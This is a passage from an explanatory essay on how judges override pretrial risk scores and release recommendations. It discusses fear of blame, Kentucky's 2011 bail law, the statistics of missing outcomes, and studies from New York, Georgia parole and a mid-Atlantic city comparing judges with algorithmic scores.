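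A Kentucky judge who kept setting bail for people with scores between 4 and 13 was therefore substituting her own tolerance of risk for that of elected lawmakers. The statute allowed this, but lawmakers have a strong claim to decide how much risk a state should accept, and a judge's greater caution is not a fact about the defendant. A judge has better grounds for treating the cutoff as advice when a pretrial agency or a local committee set it.

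### What detention costs

A judge can also set a low cutoff because she underestimates the harm of jail. McKay notes that even a few days in jail can make a person lose their job and traumatise their family. Detention also makes a conviction more likely, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Pleading guilty to a minor charge can be the quickest way home, even for someone who is innocent.

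Such harms are difficult to measure because detained defendants differ from released ones in ways that also affect their employment and convictions. Albright cites a 2018 study by Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang as evidence that detention affects the likelihood of conviction. The study addressed this measurement problem by using the random assignment of judges. Defendants assigned to a strict judge are more likely to be detained than similar defendants assigned to a lenient one. If the first group later has more convictions or less employment, detention is the likely cause.

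These harms belong in the numerator of the cutoff formula. A judge who counts only lost days as the harm of detention, and considers misconduct four times as bad, has a cutoff of 25%. If she learned about the lost jobs and additional guilty pleas, she might decide that detention is 60% worse than she had assumed. Her cutoff would then rise to 40%, and she would release Dale.

Her earlier harsh overrides were not errors in the sense used here, because she may have predicted misconduct well. A more accurate risk score would not have changed them, but learning what happens to people in jail might have.

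### How blame lowers the cutoff

The harms discussed so far fall on defendants and the public, but a judge's decision can also harm the judge herself. If she releases someone who then hurts a stranger, reporters and political opponents can name her. If she jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody will ever find out that he would have. McKay describes the same imbalance among lenders, who learn which loans went bad but never which rejected applicants would have repaid.

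Under the rules in Dale's court, misconduct counts as two and a half times as bad as detention. A judge might agree with that and still worry about her reputation. If the prospect of blame adds 1.5 to that figure, she counts misconduct as four times as bad as detention, and her cutoff falls from 40% to 25%. She detains Dale even though she accepts both his score and how the rules weigh the public interest.

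A recommendation to release can offset some of this, because the judge can say she followed the rules if Dale misses court. If that halves the blame, the weight she gives misconduct falls to 3.25, her cutoff rises to about 31%, and she releases Dale. In one version of the Kentucky study, Albright calls this protection "reputational cover".

A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect, because it increases the blame a judge faces if she releases someone and something goes wrong. If it doubles the blame, her cutoff for people with that recommendation drops to about 18%. Fear of blame can therefore explain many harsh overrides, as well as why a judge follows recommendations both to release and to detain. It doesn't explain lenient overrides well, because they expose a judge to the most criticism.

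Press coverage illustrates that exposure. When TribLive reported on a Pittsburgh magistrate who had released two men later wanted as fugitives, it noted that pretrial services had recommended jail in both cases. Albright mentions the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal in 2021 after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

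Judges can also choose when to cite a score as protection from blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, partly because of public scrutiny. A judge who cites a high score when she jails one person but does not mention a low score when she jails the next is using the tool to justify her decisions. A reviewer who read only the cases in which she mentioned a score would conclude that she usually followed it.

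Fear of blame can make money bail especially attractive to judges. Albright's model assumes that nobody faults a judge when a person who paid bail commits misconduct, because she had already chosen the harsher option. If half of defendants would fail to pay, setting bail leads to detention only half the time, so its expected downside for her is half that of ordering detention. Her cutoff for setting bail is therefore half her cutoff for detention. A judge who cared only about public harm would have no such reason to set bail at lower risks, because people who pay can still miss court or be arrested. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail does not change how often this happens.

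### Kentucky's natural experiment

This explanation needs evidence that judges behave differently when a recommendation protects them from blame. Kentucky is an unusually good place to test this because judges there had risk scores before they had recommendations.

A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up the points and telephoned a judge within a day of the booking. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but did not report the number of points. The judge then decided in a few minutes. After House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, if the risk was low or moderate, the officer also passed on the legislature's recommendation of "lenient bail", Albright's term for release without posting money. A judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to override it.

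If recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should not have changed bail decisions, because judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common for low and moderate scores and stayed the same for high ones.

Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method did not change. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

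The first research design, differences-in-differences, compares the change in lenient bail among people with low and moderate scores with the change among people with high scores. Anything that made all judges more lenient that June should have affected both groups equally. The share of people with low and moderate scores who received lenient bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

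The second design focuses on the line between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are nearly alike but only those with 13 get the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. Officers could already describe a 13 as "moderate" and a 14 as "high", and people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% rate of lenient bail among people who scored 14.

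The law also required officers to report the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already used this label by looking at the line between low and moderate scores, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in lenient bail at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a 30–40% rise in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

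Albright then looked at people whom any judge would recognise as low risk. They faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, with no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed hearings. A low-risk label gives a judge almost no new information about them. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail, already 66%, also rose by about 15 percentage points.

### Whether cover is the right explanation

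The Kentucky results are strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when the predictions stay the same, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright claims only that the results are "consistent with" that explanation, and several others deserve consideration.

The recommendation may have contained information after all. A judge can learn from the label "moderate risk" that someone is riskier than a low-risk person, but not how often such people miss court or get arrested. When the legislature recommended release for the whole moderate group, a judge could reasonably have inferred that their risk was lower than she had thought. This might explain some of the change near the line at 14. The explanation is much less convincing for people with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, whom judges already had little reason to fear.

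Judges may also have been obeying the legislature. A judge who believes that lawmakers should decide how much risk the state accepts would raise her cutoff when they asked her to, even if nobody would blame her. This explanation predicts the same results as the cover explanation in every comparison that Albright makes, including the lack of change among high scores, and it fits the zero-score cases equally well.

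Another possible explanation is the effort of overriding. Starting in June 2011, a judge who set money bail against a recommendation had to tell an officer why. The explanation could be brief, but these decisions took only minutes, and people often accept a default when any alternative requires a reason. Albright's data do not include the telephone conversations between officers and judges, so they cannot separate this explanation from the others.

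Finally, something else that happened at the same time could explain the result. The law had about 110 sections, and the period before it took effect lasted less than three months, which is too short to check well whether the groups were already diverging. But it is hard to think of another cause that would affect cases scored 13 but not those scored 14.

Evidence from other settings also suggests that recommendations affect decisions, but it doesn't establish why. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines in which officials' arithmetic mistakes led to incorrect recommendations. These mistakes changed the sentences, even though the offenders were no different. Albright also cites a study in which immigration officers released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's predictions had changed at the same time.

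Cover from blame is a plausible part of the explanation, along with deference to lawmakers and the small effort of giving a reason. None of the three depends on new information about the defendant, so each means that judges' cutoffs moved while defendants' risk stayed the same. The cutoffs moved only partway, since after the law judges still set money bail for about half of the people for whom it recommended none.

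### Judges before an election

Elections offer a more direct test of whether fear of blame affects judges' decisions. A judge who is soon up for election has more to lose from bad publicity, but the defendants she sees are no riskier than those she saw six months earlier.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. They compared 17 judges who were up for reelection in 2017 with 38 who were not, using 38,953 hearings held between November 2016 and July 2019. The two groups heard very similar cases. In each, 43% of defendants faced a felony charge and the tool recommended detention for 20%.

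Just before the election, judges who were on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, which means they made fewer lenient overrides. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

Several of the alternative explanations for Kentucky do not apply here. The recommendations and the rules for overriding them did not change with the election calendar, and no legislature asked these judges to be stricter for a few months. If the judges had learned something about high-risk defendants, they should have kept acting on it after the election. Fear of blame is the most natural explanation. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for violence, which Albright considers another possible sign of that fear.

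The additional detentions seem to have achieved little, since misconduct barely changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. If judges had jailed ten more of every hundred people recommended for detention, only two more of every hundred defendants would have been in jail. Even if a third of these additional detainees would otherwise have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

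These judges changed their standard after the election, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on the month of his arrest. This is hard to defend on the democratic grounds that voters are entitled to judges who share their tolerance of risk. If the judges had been adopting the voters' standard, they would have had no reason to abandon it once the election was over.

A harsh override made out of fear of blame does not fit neatly into error, discretion or bias. The judge may have predicted the risk correctly and may treat every racial group alike. The override is not a use of discretion either where the law allows her to consider only the risk of misconduct, because protecting her career is not a lawful reason to jail someone. A reviewer cannot detect this motive from a single case and would have to compare her decisions in the months before an election with those in the months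 after, and with the decisions of colleagues who were not on the ballot.

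## Estimating what detained defendants would have done

A reviewer can infer a judge's cutoff from her decisions, but needs outcomes to tell whether her overrides were errors. After a harsh override, the defendant is detained, so there is no outcome to observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's own decisions determine which defendants have a known outcome, or "label."

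The evidence on lenient overrides is also incomplete, because it covers only the people a judge chose to release. If she releases half of those recommended for detention, the half she detains may be much more dangerous or equally dangerous.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

The table describes 1,000 invented defendants, so it can include how many in each group would commit misconduct if released, which no real court knows. The court's rules recommend detention for defendants whose risk is above 40%.

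| Recommendation | Decision | Defendants | Misconduct if released | Misconduct the court sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 600 | 90 (15%) | 90 |
| Release | Detained (harsh override) | 100 | 10 (10%) | Unknown |
| Detain | Released (lenient override) | 150 | 45 (30%) | 45 |
| Detain | Detained | 150 | 90 (60%) | Unknown |

The last column shows that misconduct was twice as common after lenient overrides as among people released on the tool's advice, and that there was none after harsh overrides. A reviewer who has only that column may conclude that the judge was reckless in the lenient overrides and prudent in the harsh ones.

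Both conclusions are wrong. The 150 people she released against advice had a 30% risk, which is below the court's cutoff and half the risk of the 150 she kept in jail, so she had picked the safer people out of a risky group. Her harsh overrides were poorly chosen, because the 100 people she jailed were safer on average than the 600 she released. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the higher arrest rate that Bechtel and colleagues found after lenient overrides.

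### Borrowing outcomes from released people

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, write it as

Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ T | X

T is the judge's decision, Y(0) and Y(1) are what the defendant would do under each possible decision, and X is everything in the data. The formula means that among defendants with the same X, those the judge released and those she detained have the same average risk. It fails if she noticed something outside the data, such as a defendant's demeanour, that affected her decision and also helps predict whether he will return to court.

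Suppose that everyone with the same recommendation in the invented court also has the same score. Borrowing then gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% for the harsh overrides, whose true rate is 10%, and 30% for the people detained as recommended, whose true rate is 60%. A reviewer who believed the 30% estimate would conclude that the court should have released all 150 people detained as recommended.

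A reviewer who uses released defendants' outcomes to estimate what detained defendants with the same record would have done assumes that both groups carry the same risk. If they do, nothing else the judge saw helped her predict misconduct. This assumption is a particular problem when reviewing overrides, because whether the judge had useful information beyond the record is often the question in dispute.

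Estimating what detained defendants would have done from the outcomes of released defendants also requires the two groups to include similar people. If judges detain everyone with a certain charge and a long record, no released defendant has that combination, and any estimate for those detained has to be based on people who are less like them.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Random assignment of judges, which helped researchers measure the harms of detention, can also help fill in missing outcomes. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases more of them, what happens after her additional releases gives some evidence of how the people her colleague detained would have behaved.

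Suppose a more lenient colleague in the invented court sees another 1,000 defendants with the same mix of risks. The tool recommends release for 700 of them. She releases 680, of whom 96 commit misconduct. The first judge released 600 of her 700, with 90 cases of misconduct. The colleague's 80 extra releases added 6 cases, a rate of 7.5%. So most of the people the first judge detained against the tool's recommendation would not have committed misconduct.

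This calculation works only if the colleague would release everyone the stricter judge would, plus 80 more. But judges may disagree about whom to release as well as how many. If the colleague jails some of the 600 people the stricter judge would release and frees others in their place, the 6 additional cases can no longer be attributed to a single set of 80 people. The comparison is also misleading if the colleague orders closer supervision, because the supervision itself might improve her defendants' behavior.

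Even with perfectly random assignment, the method can only estimate outcomes for defendants whom the most lenient judge would release. The colleague detained 20 people whom the tool recommended releasing, and no comparison with her can establish what they would have done if released. The study of the mid-Atlantic city estimates outcomes for such people by extrapolating the trend across judges.

### Best-case and worst-case bounds

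A more cautious reviewer can treat the outcomes for those 20 people as unknown and calculate a range. Misconduct among all 700 would total 96 cases if none of the 20 would have committed misconduct, and 116 if all of them would have. The stricter judge's 700 are similar, and 90 of the people she released committed misconduct, so her 100 harsh overrides must account for the remaining 6 to 26 cases. This range includes the true figure in the table, which is 10.

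The range still requires that the judges have similar caseloads and that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, but it no longer requires that the two judges would choose the same people.

A range can be enough to detect a mistake. If a judge predicts risk accurately, releases everyone below a single cutoff and detains everyone above it, no group she releases can have a higher misconduct rate than a group she detains would have had. This judge released 150 people with a rate of 30% and jailed 100 whose rate could not have exceeded 26%. Either she misjudged the risks or she used different cutoffs for the two groups. The test cannot determine whether the releases or the detentions were the mistake, because that depends on which cutoff she should have used.

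Bounds are often too wide to be useful. Suppose that, of the 300 people recommended for detention, the colleague released 170, of whom 53 committed misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the 130 she detained might have committed misconduct if released, so the rate among the 150 whom the first judge detained could be as low as 5% or as high as 92%. Small samples add further uncertainty. A difference of 6 cases could easily be chance, so a reviewer would want thousands of cases for each judge.

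### How much would a hidden fact have to matter?

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the assumption behind the borrowed estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented court, the borrowed estimate of risk for the harsh overrides is 15%. Their true risk would have to be about 2.7 times as high to reach the 40% cutoff, so the conclusion that the court should have released them is fairly robust. The borrowed estimate for people detained as recommended is 30%, and their true risk would have to be only a third higher to reach the cutoff. The conclusion that the court should have released them too would therefore fail if judges could recognise even moderately dangerous people.

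Jung and colleagues formalise this by giving each defendant an unobserved number, *u*, which stands for everything relevant that the judge saw but the data lack. The number can affect both her decision and the defendant's behaviour, and they assume that ignorability holds once *u* is added to the recorded facts. Older methods repeat the estimate with different assumed strengths for these effects and report the results as a range. Jung and colleagues instead average over many plausible strengths, giving little weight to those that fit the data badly.

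They tested it with 165,055 cases of non-violent offences from a large city, in which judges either released defendants on recognizance or set bail. They used these cases to build artificial datasets in which they knew how every defendant would behave under either decision, then hid part of that information and checked whether the method could recover it. It did so under a variety of conditions. They also found that it is often possible to rank defendants correctly by risk even when the estimated levels of risk are wrong.

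These tests are encouraging, but they cannot establish whether the method works in a real court. The artificial defendants behave according to equations that the researchers wrote, and nobody knows what real detained defendants would have done. The method also requires a judgement about how strong a hidden fact could plausibly be. Two reviewers who disagree about how much judges learn in a four-minute hearing could therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

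### Judges and a prediction model in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to measure judges' mistakes despite missing outcomes. They began with every arrest in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. Judges released roughly 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released missed court. State law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, not the risk of a new offence.

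Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. They could train it only on released defendants, and they tested it on cases they had kept out of the training.

The main simulation ranked defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest risk first. If the model had released as many people as the judges did, missed court dates (which the paper calls "crime") would have fallen by 24.7%, from about 11 to about 8.5 per hundred defendants. The model could instead have kept missed court dates at their existing level and jailed 41.9% fewer people, detaining about 15 of every hundred defendants instead of 26.

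Both figures depend partly on borrowed outcomes, because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore added a comparison that uses only known outcomes. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. They then checked whether the stricter judges had done as well with similar caseloads.

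The strictest judges did not confine their additional detentions to the riskiest people. According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023), they could have jailed the same number of people and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime, or achieved the same reduction while jailing only 48.2% as many.

This comparison can remove people from a lenient judge's releases, but it cannot add people whom even lenient judges jailed. So the evidence that strict judges chose the wrong additional people to detain is stronger than the estimate that the city could have cut jailing by 41.9%.

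Judges also released defendants at surprisingly similar rates even when their predicted risks were very different. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and those released missed court 56.3% of the time, almost four times the average rate. A high risk cutoff for detention would not explain this alone, because the city's judges also jailed many lower-risk people.

### Did judges give too much weight to the current charge?

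Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, attributes much of the gap to "Current Offense Bias", a tendency to put too much emphasis on the defendant's current charge. A judge who does this will treat a man with a long history of missed hearings as safe because his current charge is minor, and a man with no such history as risky because his charge is serious. Sunstein compares it to availability bias, in which people overestimate the probability of whatever comes to mind most easily. The idea is plausible, but Kleinberg and colleagues gave the finding only two brief sentences, as the Blog of the APA essay acknowledges.

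A judge can give weight to the charge without making a prediction error. She might correctly predict that a man accused of a serious assault will return to court and still want to jail him because she fears what he might do in the meantime. New York law did not let her act on that fear, so her decision would be outside her discretion even though her prediction was correct.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried to separate mistaken predictions from unusual preferences. They studied the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York data, all with at least 5,000. Checks on defendants' characteristics supported the assumption that judges in the same courtroom and shift were assigned similar defendants. They divided defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and used the most lenient fifth of judges to set an upper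 limit on how often the defendants each judge detained would have missed court if released.

They then looked for the contradiction described above, in which a judge releases a riskier group while detaining a safer one. They allowed each judge to have any private information that might improve her predictions, and to set different cutoffs by defendants' race, by their age, or by whether they were charged with a felony. At least 20% of the 25 judges still made choices that neither could explain. These judges treated people with low and high predicted risks too much alike.

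A judge who passes this test may still be making mistakes, because the upper limits are too loose to catch them all. A judge who fails it may have a preference that the researchers did not allow for. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail single parents. If single parents also miss court more often because they cannot find childcare, she will release a risky group for a reason unrelated to bad prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig state that their result depends on ruling out such preferences.

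The New York results don't measure overrides of a score, because the judges never saw the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built. At the time, they received a simpler release recommendation from a local non-profit. The study can show that better predictions were possible from the recorded facts, which is a reason to doubt judges' unaided rankings. That doesn't establish that a judge who overrides the PSA is wrong, because the PSA uses nine factors and was not fitted to hundreds of thousands of local cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine-learning models predict crime better than older scoring methods, and on how algorithms compare with judges in general. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so even the city's own judges now work under different conditions.

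### Judges who usually follow recommendations to release

In a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Anwar and colleagues came closer to examining harsh overrides directly. They compared judges who often followed an actual tool's recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet recidivism rates among all defendants assigned to the two groups did not differ. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often.

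The judges who departed from the tool often did so because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than it did, which resembles the emphasis on the current charge in New York. The tool had already counted some of these facts, so many harsh overrides seem to have come from giving the same information more weight rather than from having new information.

Suppose each kind of judge sees 100 similar defendants, and one releases 20 while the other releases 65. If five of each 100 are arrested again, the 45 additional releases added no arrests. Taken literally, this would mean that none of those 45 people was arrested, which is hard to believe if the count stops when the case ends. The result is easier to understand over a longer period, because detained people eventually leave jail and can be arrested too. Detention may then have postponed some offences, or made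 others more likely because people lost their jobs. There might also be a modest real difference that is too small to detect in the data.

On any of these readings, the harsh overrides achieved little for public safety that anyone could detect. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who seldom follow the tool could release more people without making the public less safe. That is good evidence against a habit of overriding recommendations to release, but it has limits:

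- Judges who followed the tool often and judges who seldom did tended to represent different areas. If defendants differ between those areas, part of the comparison is between defendants rather than between judges.
- Equal averages can conceal good decisions. A judge might correctly detain one very dangerous man and needlessly detain thirty others, and her group's recidivism rate would barely register the first decision.
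- Recidivism does not include missed court dates, so a judge who detained people because she expected them to flee could have been right about that.
- The comparison concerns recommendations to release, and therefore provides no evidence about lenient overrides.

### Parole, where both kinds of override have outcomes

Missing outcomes are much less of a problem in parole supervision, because parolees stay in the community however closely an officer decides to watch them. In the working paper *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell directs planning and analysis at the state department that supervises the parolees.

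Georgia's tool gave each parolee a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 led to a recommendation of standard supervision, scores from 6 to 8 to high supervision, and scores of 9 and 10 to specialised supervision. A harsh override put someone under closer supervision than the tool recommended, and a lenient override did the reverse. The researchers concentrated on 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, next to the lines between levels. Officers made 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient overrides in this group. (Parts of the paper give the two counts the other way round, but its averages fit only this version.)

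The table gives the share of each group whom police arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within three years.

| Recommended supervision | Officer agreed | Harsh override | Lenient override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

After adjustment for various combinations of criminal history, demographics and parole conditions, harsh overrides were associated with a recidivism rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides had no statistically significant association with recidivism. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that closer supervision reduced recidivism among the people officers selected for it, and that officers could supervise others less closely without increasing crime.

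The second conclusion is useful for a department with too few officers. After all the adjustments, the estimate for lenient overrides is consistent with an increase of about one percentage point, but not a much larger one.

The first conclusion is less secure, because officers chose whom to override. The paper describes officers as randomly assigned to parolees, which would allow a comparison of the whole caseloads of officers who override often and officers who rarely do. But its main estimates compare people who received an override with people who did not, and random assignment of officers does not make those two groups alike. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit must be larger than the estimate, because officers gave closer supervision to riskier people. People who received harsh overrides did have more convictions for violence. But they were also slightly older and had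 fewer previous felony and property arrests, all of which usually go with less reoffending. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect differences that existed before supervision began.

Even if the benefit is real, it does not support harsh overrides in bail hearings. Closer supervision can change how a parolee behaves, and researchers can observe whether it does. Jail keeps almost every defendant from missing court, including those who would have returned on their own. Misconduct is therefore almost certain to fall after harsh overrides, so the fall does not show whether the judge chose the right people. Detention is also a much greater burden than supervision. A parolee under high supervision has more appointments but can usually still work, while a detained defendant loses his liberty before any conviction.

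The parole design would transfer better to overrides that leave the defendant at home. If a matrix recommends text-message reminders and the judge orders an ankle monitor instead, the court can observe the outcome, as it can when the judge follows the matrix. A court that assigns judges by rota could compare those outcomes across judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

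## Comparing judge and score at the same release rate

The mid-Atlantic city discussed earlier offers the most direct evidence on whether judges' overrides improve on a score. Unlike the judges in the New York studies, its judges saw the score that researchers compared them with. A rota gave them similar caseloads, which helps with the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 bail hearings held by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

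Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its main results are the same as in their 2023 working paper, and the more detailed figures below come from the working paper.

### How the comparison works

A judge's misconduct rate is the share of the people she releases who then miss court or are arrested again. Ranking judges by this rate would be unfair to lenient ones, who release riskier people and should expect more misconduct even if they predict it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at her own release rate, in four steps:

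1. Calculate the judge's release rate and her misconduct rate.
2. Move the score's cutoff until it would release the same share of defendants as she did.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released exactly the people at or below that cutoff.
4. Subtract this estimate from the judge's misconduct rate.

In symbols, the result for judge *j* is

ΔM = M(j) − M(s(j))

where M(j) is her misconduct rate and s(j) is the cutoff that gives the score her release rate. A positive number means that her overrides made release decisions less accurate, and a negative number means that they made them more accurate.

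The NCA score is based on a detailed point total, so the cutoff can be moved in small steps. The table gives some of the estimates for the score.

| Release everyone with at most | Share of defendants released | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 16 points | 74.9% | 12.7% |
| 18 points (the designers' cutoff) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 20 points | 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 23 points (all defendants) | 100% | 14.7% |

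Suppose a judge releases 75% of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 12.7%. She is much stricter than the score's designers and makes many harsh overrides, but the difference between her misconduct rate and the score's at the same release rate is zero. If she had only lowered the cutoff to 16 points and kept the score's ranking, she would have released the same people as the score at that cutoff, so the two rates would have to match. The comparison therefore removes the effect of a different cutoff, and any difference comes from the judge ranking defendants differently than the score does.

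A second judge who also releases 75% of defendants but has a misconduct rate of 15% is 2.3 percentage points worse than the score. A third has the same 15% rate but releases 92%, so she is only 0.8 points worse. A fourth releases 85% and has a rate of 12%, so she is almost 2 points better than the score. Overrides that no single cutoff explains can show that a judge ranks people differently from the score, but we need outcomes to tell whether her ranking is better.

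### Filling in the missing outcomes

The third step requires outcomes for people whom the score would release but judges jailed. For the 31,992 defendants with a recommendation to release, Angelova and colleagues calculated the share each judge released and the share of those released who committed misconduct. They plotted these two numbers for each of the 62 judges, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone in the group would have no missing outcomes, so her misconduct rate would be the average risk of the whole group. The estimated average is 13.8%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.8 points.

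They repeated this for each cutoff. The method requires only that the average trend across judges continue up to a 100% release rate. Unlike the simplest comparison of two judges, it doesn't require a lenient judge to release everyone a strict judge would release. The extrapolation is short for people with low scores, because many judges released nearly all of them. It is longer for the full caseload, where judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%.

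### How the judges performed

On average, judges' release decisions led to misconduct rates 2.4 percentage points higher than the score's at the same release rates (standard error 0.5). The court-wide figures show about the same gap. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives the score a misconduct rate of about 13.5% at that release rate. The difference amounts to roughly 750 of the 31,350 people released.

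Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the average for all defendants, at any release rate. A judge with a higher misconduct rate must have released people who were riskier, on average, than those she jailed.

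The 90% is a statistical estimate for judges as a group. In the raw data, 76% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the score, but many of the individual results are too noisy to trust. The average judge released about 500 people, and with that many, chance typically moves a misconduct rate by about 1.6 points. A judge who is really 2 points worse than the score would therefore look better than it about one time in nine. Angelova and colleagues used a statistical model to remove this noise from the overall distribution, which raised the share to 90%. A court that wanted to give the best 10% more freedom could not reliably identify them from these data.

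However, judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For every point by which they predicted from the earlier half that a judge would do worse than the score, she did 0.69 points worse in the later half.

A more sophisticated machine-learning score, built from the same recorded facts, reduced misconduct by another 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than it. All of these comparisons are between judges' decisions and following a score in every case. They don't show whether judges do better with a score than without one, which a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test.

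A lower misconduct rate means fewer people committing misconduct if the number released stays the same, but not necessarily if it rises. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7% by releasing everyone. But that would have meant releasing 6,505 more people, and the number committing misconduct would have risen from about 4,985 to about 5,565.

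### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into two groups. The weaker group is the 43 judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the score, and the stronger group is the other 19. Only 10% of the judges, or about six, are thought to beat the score, so many in the stronger group may be no better than the score.

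The two groups overrode recommendations about equally often. Police work was the only background that predicted which group a judge belonged to; experience, sex, party registration and a law degree did not. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their misconduct rates relative to the score were 2.5 points higher than those of other judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may accustom people to making fast decisions without considering alternatives. With many traits tested on 62 judges, one may stand out by chance, although the 2.5-point difference is more than three times its standard error.

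The groups also weighed the facts behind the score in much the same way. For example, both put extra weight on probation or parole. For each group, the researchers trained a model to predict from these facts whom its judges would release. They then estimated how the judges would have performed if they had always decided as their group's model predicted.

| Misconduct rate compared with the score, in percentage points | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
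|---|---|---|
| Total difference | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Part due to habits in using recorded facts | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Part due to departures from those habits | +2.8 | −1.7 |

About four-fifths of the weaker judges' shortfall arose when they departed from their own usual pattern. They could have avoided most of it without following the score, by applying their own standards consistently to similar cases.

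Angelova and colleagues attribute these departures mainly to private information, which the stronger judges used well and the weaker ones used badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that noise unrelated to the defendant, such as the judge's fatigue, can also lead a judge away from her usual pattern.

Some of the private information was in the written report that judges received. The weaker judges were 9 points less likely to release people with an out-of-state address than otherwise similar defendants, and the stronger judges were 3 points less likely. Such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. If the judge who jailed Dale, the invented shoplifter, because of his out-of-state address sat in this city, her override would probably be an error. The weaker judges also reacted more than the stronger ones to a missing telephone number, another poor predictor, and gave too little weight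 to some better predictors, including a charge of violence against an adult.

These facts explain only a small part of the difference between the groups, though. When the researchers added the private information in the report to their models, the part due to departures from habit barely changed, at +2.5 points for the weaker judges and −1.7 for the stronger ones. The stronger judges' apparent skill is therefore mostly unexplained by the listed facts. Some of it is probably luck, because the researchers sorted judges into groups using the same outcomes they then compared, but the consistency between earlier and later cases suggests that it is not all luck.

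Money bail may also be part of the explanation. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set it, which gave them more chances to free or jail someone by accident. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, 73% of the stronger judges but only 35% of the weaker ones gave a defendant's finances above-median importance when deciding whether to impose money bail.

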